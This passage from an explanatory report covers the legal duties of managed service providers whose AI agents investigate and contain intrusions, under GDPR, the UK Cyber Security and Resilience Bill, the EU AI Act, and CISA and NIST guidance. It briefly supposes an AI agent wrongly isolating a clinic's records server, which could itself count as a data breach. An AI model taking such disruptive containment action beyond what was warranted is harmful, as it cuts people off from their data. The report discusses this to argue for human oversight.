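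Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a client that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a provider that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. A processor must follow the controller's documented instructions. The client's matrix can form part of those instructions, which gives it legal effect beyond the contract. A processor that acts outside lawful instructions can be liable to the people whose data it handles if they suffer damage as a result.

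As a processor, the provider also needs the client's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. The authorisation can be general, but the provider must then tell the client about any changes so that it can object. If the agent sends log entries with employees' names to an outside model company, that company is probably another processor. A provider that switches model companies may therefore have to notify all 200 clients.

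A processor that learns of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must then notify the regulator, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. At the accountancy firm, an intruder has been in a mailbox full of customers' details, and the 72 hours probably start when the analyst tells the firm's contact this by phone at 02:21. The firm would need its own lawyer or adviser for the notification, since Sophos, for one, excludes breach notification guidance from its incident response.

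A wrongful containment can itself be a data breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, counts even a temporary loss of access to personal data as a possible breach and gives a hospital's patient records as an example. If an AI agent wrongly isolates the server that holds a clinic's records, the clinic may have to notify the regulator even if no data was stolen.

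#### The UK Bill

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, it would extend existing network security regulations to medium and large managed service providers, about 1,000 companies by the government's estimate. Smaller providers would mostly be exempt unless a regulator designated them as critical suppliers.

Providers would have to manage risks to the systems they rely on, give notice of serious incidents within 24 hours, and send a full report within 72 hours. They would also have to tell customers likely to be harmed by an incident. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

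The Bill defines a managed service by the ongoing management of a customer's IT through access to the customer's systems. This definition seems to cover containment, whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. Parliament can amend the Bill before passing it, and many of its details depend on later regulations, so a provider should check the current text and start dates before treating any of these duties as law.

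#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. Courts use recitals to interpret the Act, but recitals are not rules in themselves.

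An agent that only investigates and contains intrusions therefore probably falls outside the high-risk category, even at a power company. The recital covers only components intended "solely" for cybersecurity, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that also balanced the load on the grid. AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour at work can be high-risk under a separate heading, so a client shouldn't reuse a security agent to judge its staff.

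Other parts of the Act may still apply. For example, if the agent phones the firm's contact, the contact generally has to be told that the caller is an AI system.

### Official guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. It is the first guidance from the five countries' cybersecurity agencies specifically about AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). Its advice to give each agent a distinct identity and few privileges also applies to a managed service provider's agents.

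Older advice may be more useful for the factory. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies published principles for using AI with operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend human oversight and ways for equipment to fail safely if the AI goes wrong. This advice supports the factory's rule that somebody must phone before isolating the production server.

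Besides its work on agent identity, NIST is adapting its general security standards to AI. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In December it published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, part of which covers using AI for defence. Following these documents is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

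Official guidance can still affect who pays damages, because a court may use it in a negligence claim as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Crowell & Moring expect compliance demands to increase and advise organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". If a provider uses one identity with full privileges across 200 clients and an intruder steals it, the clients' lawyers will ask why the provider ignored public advice from five governments.
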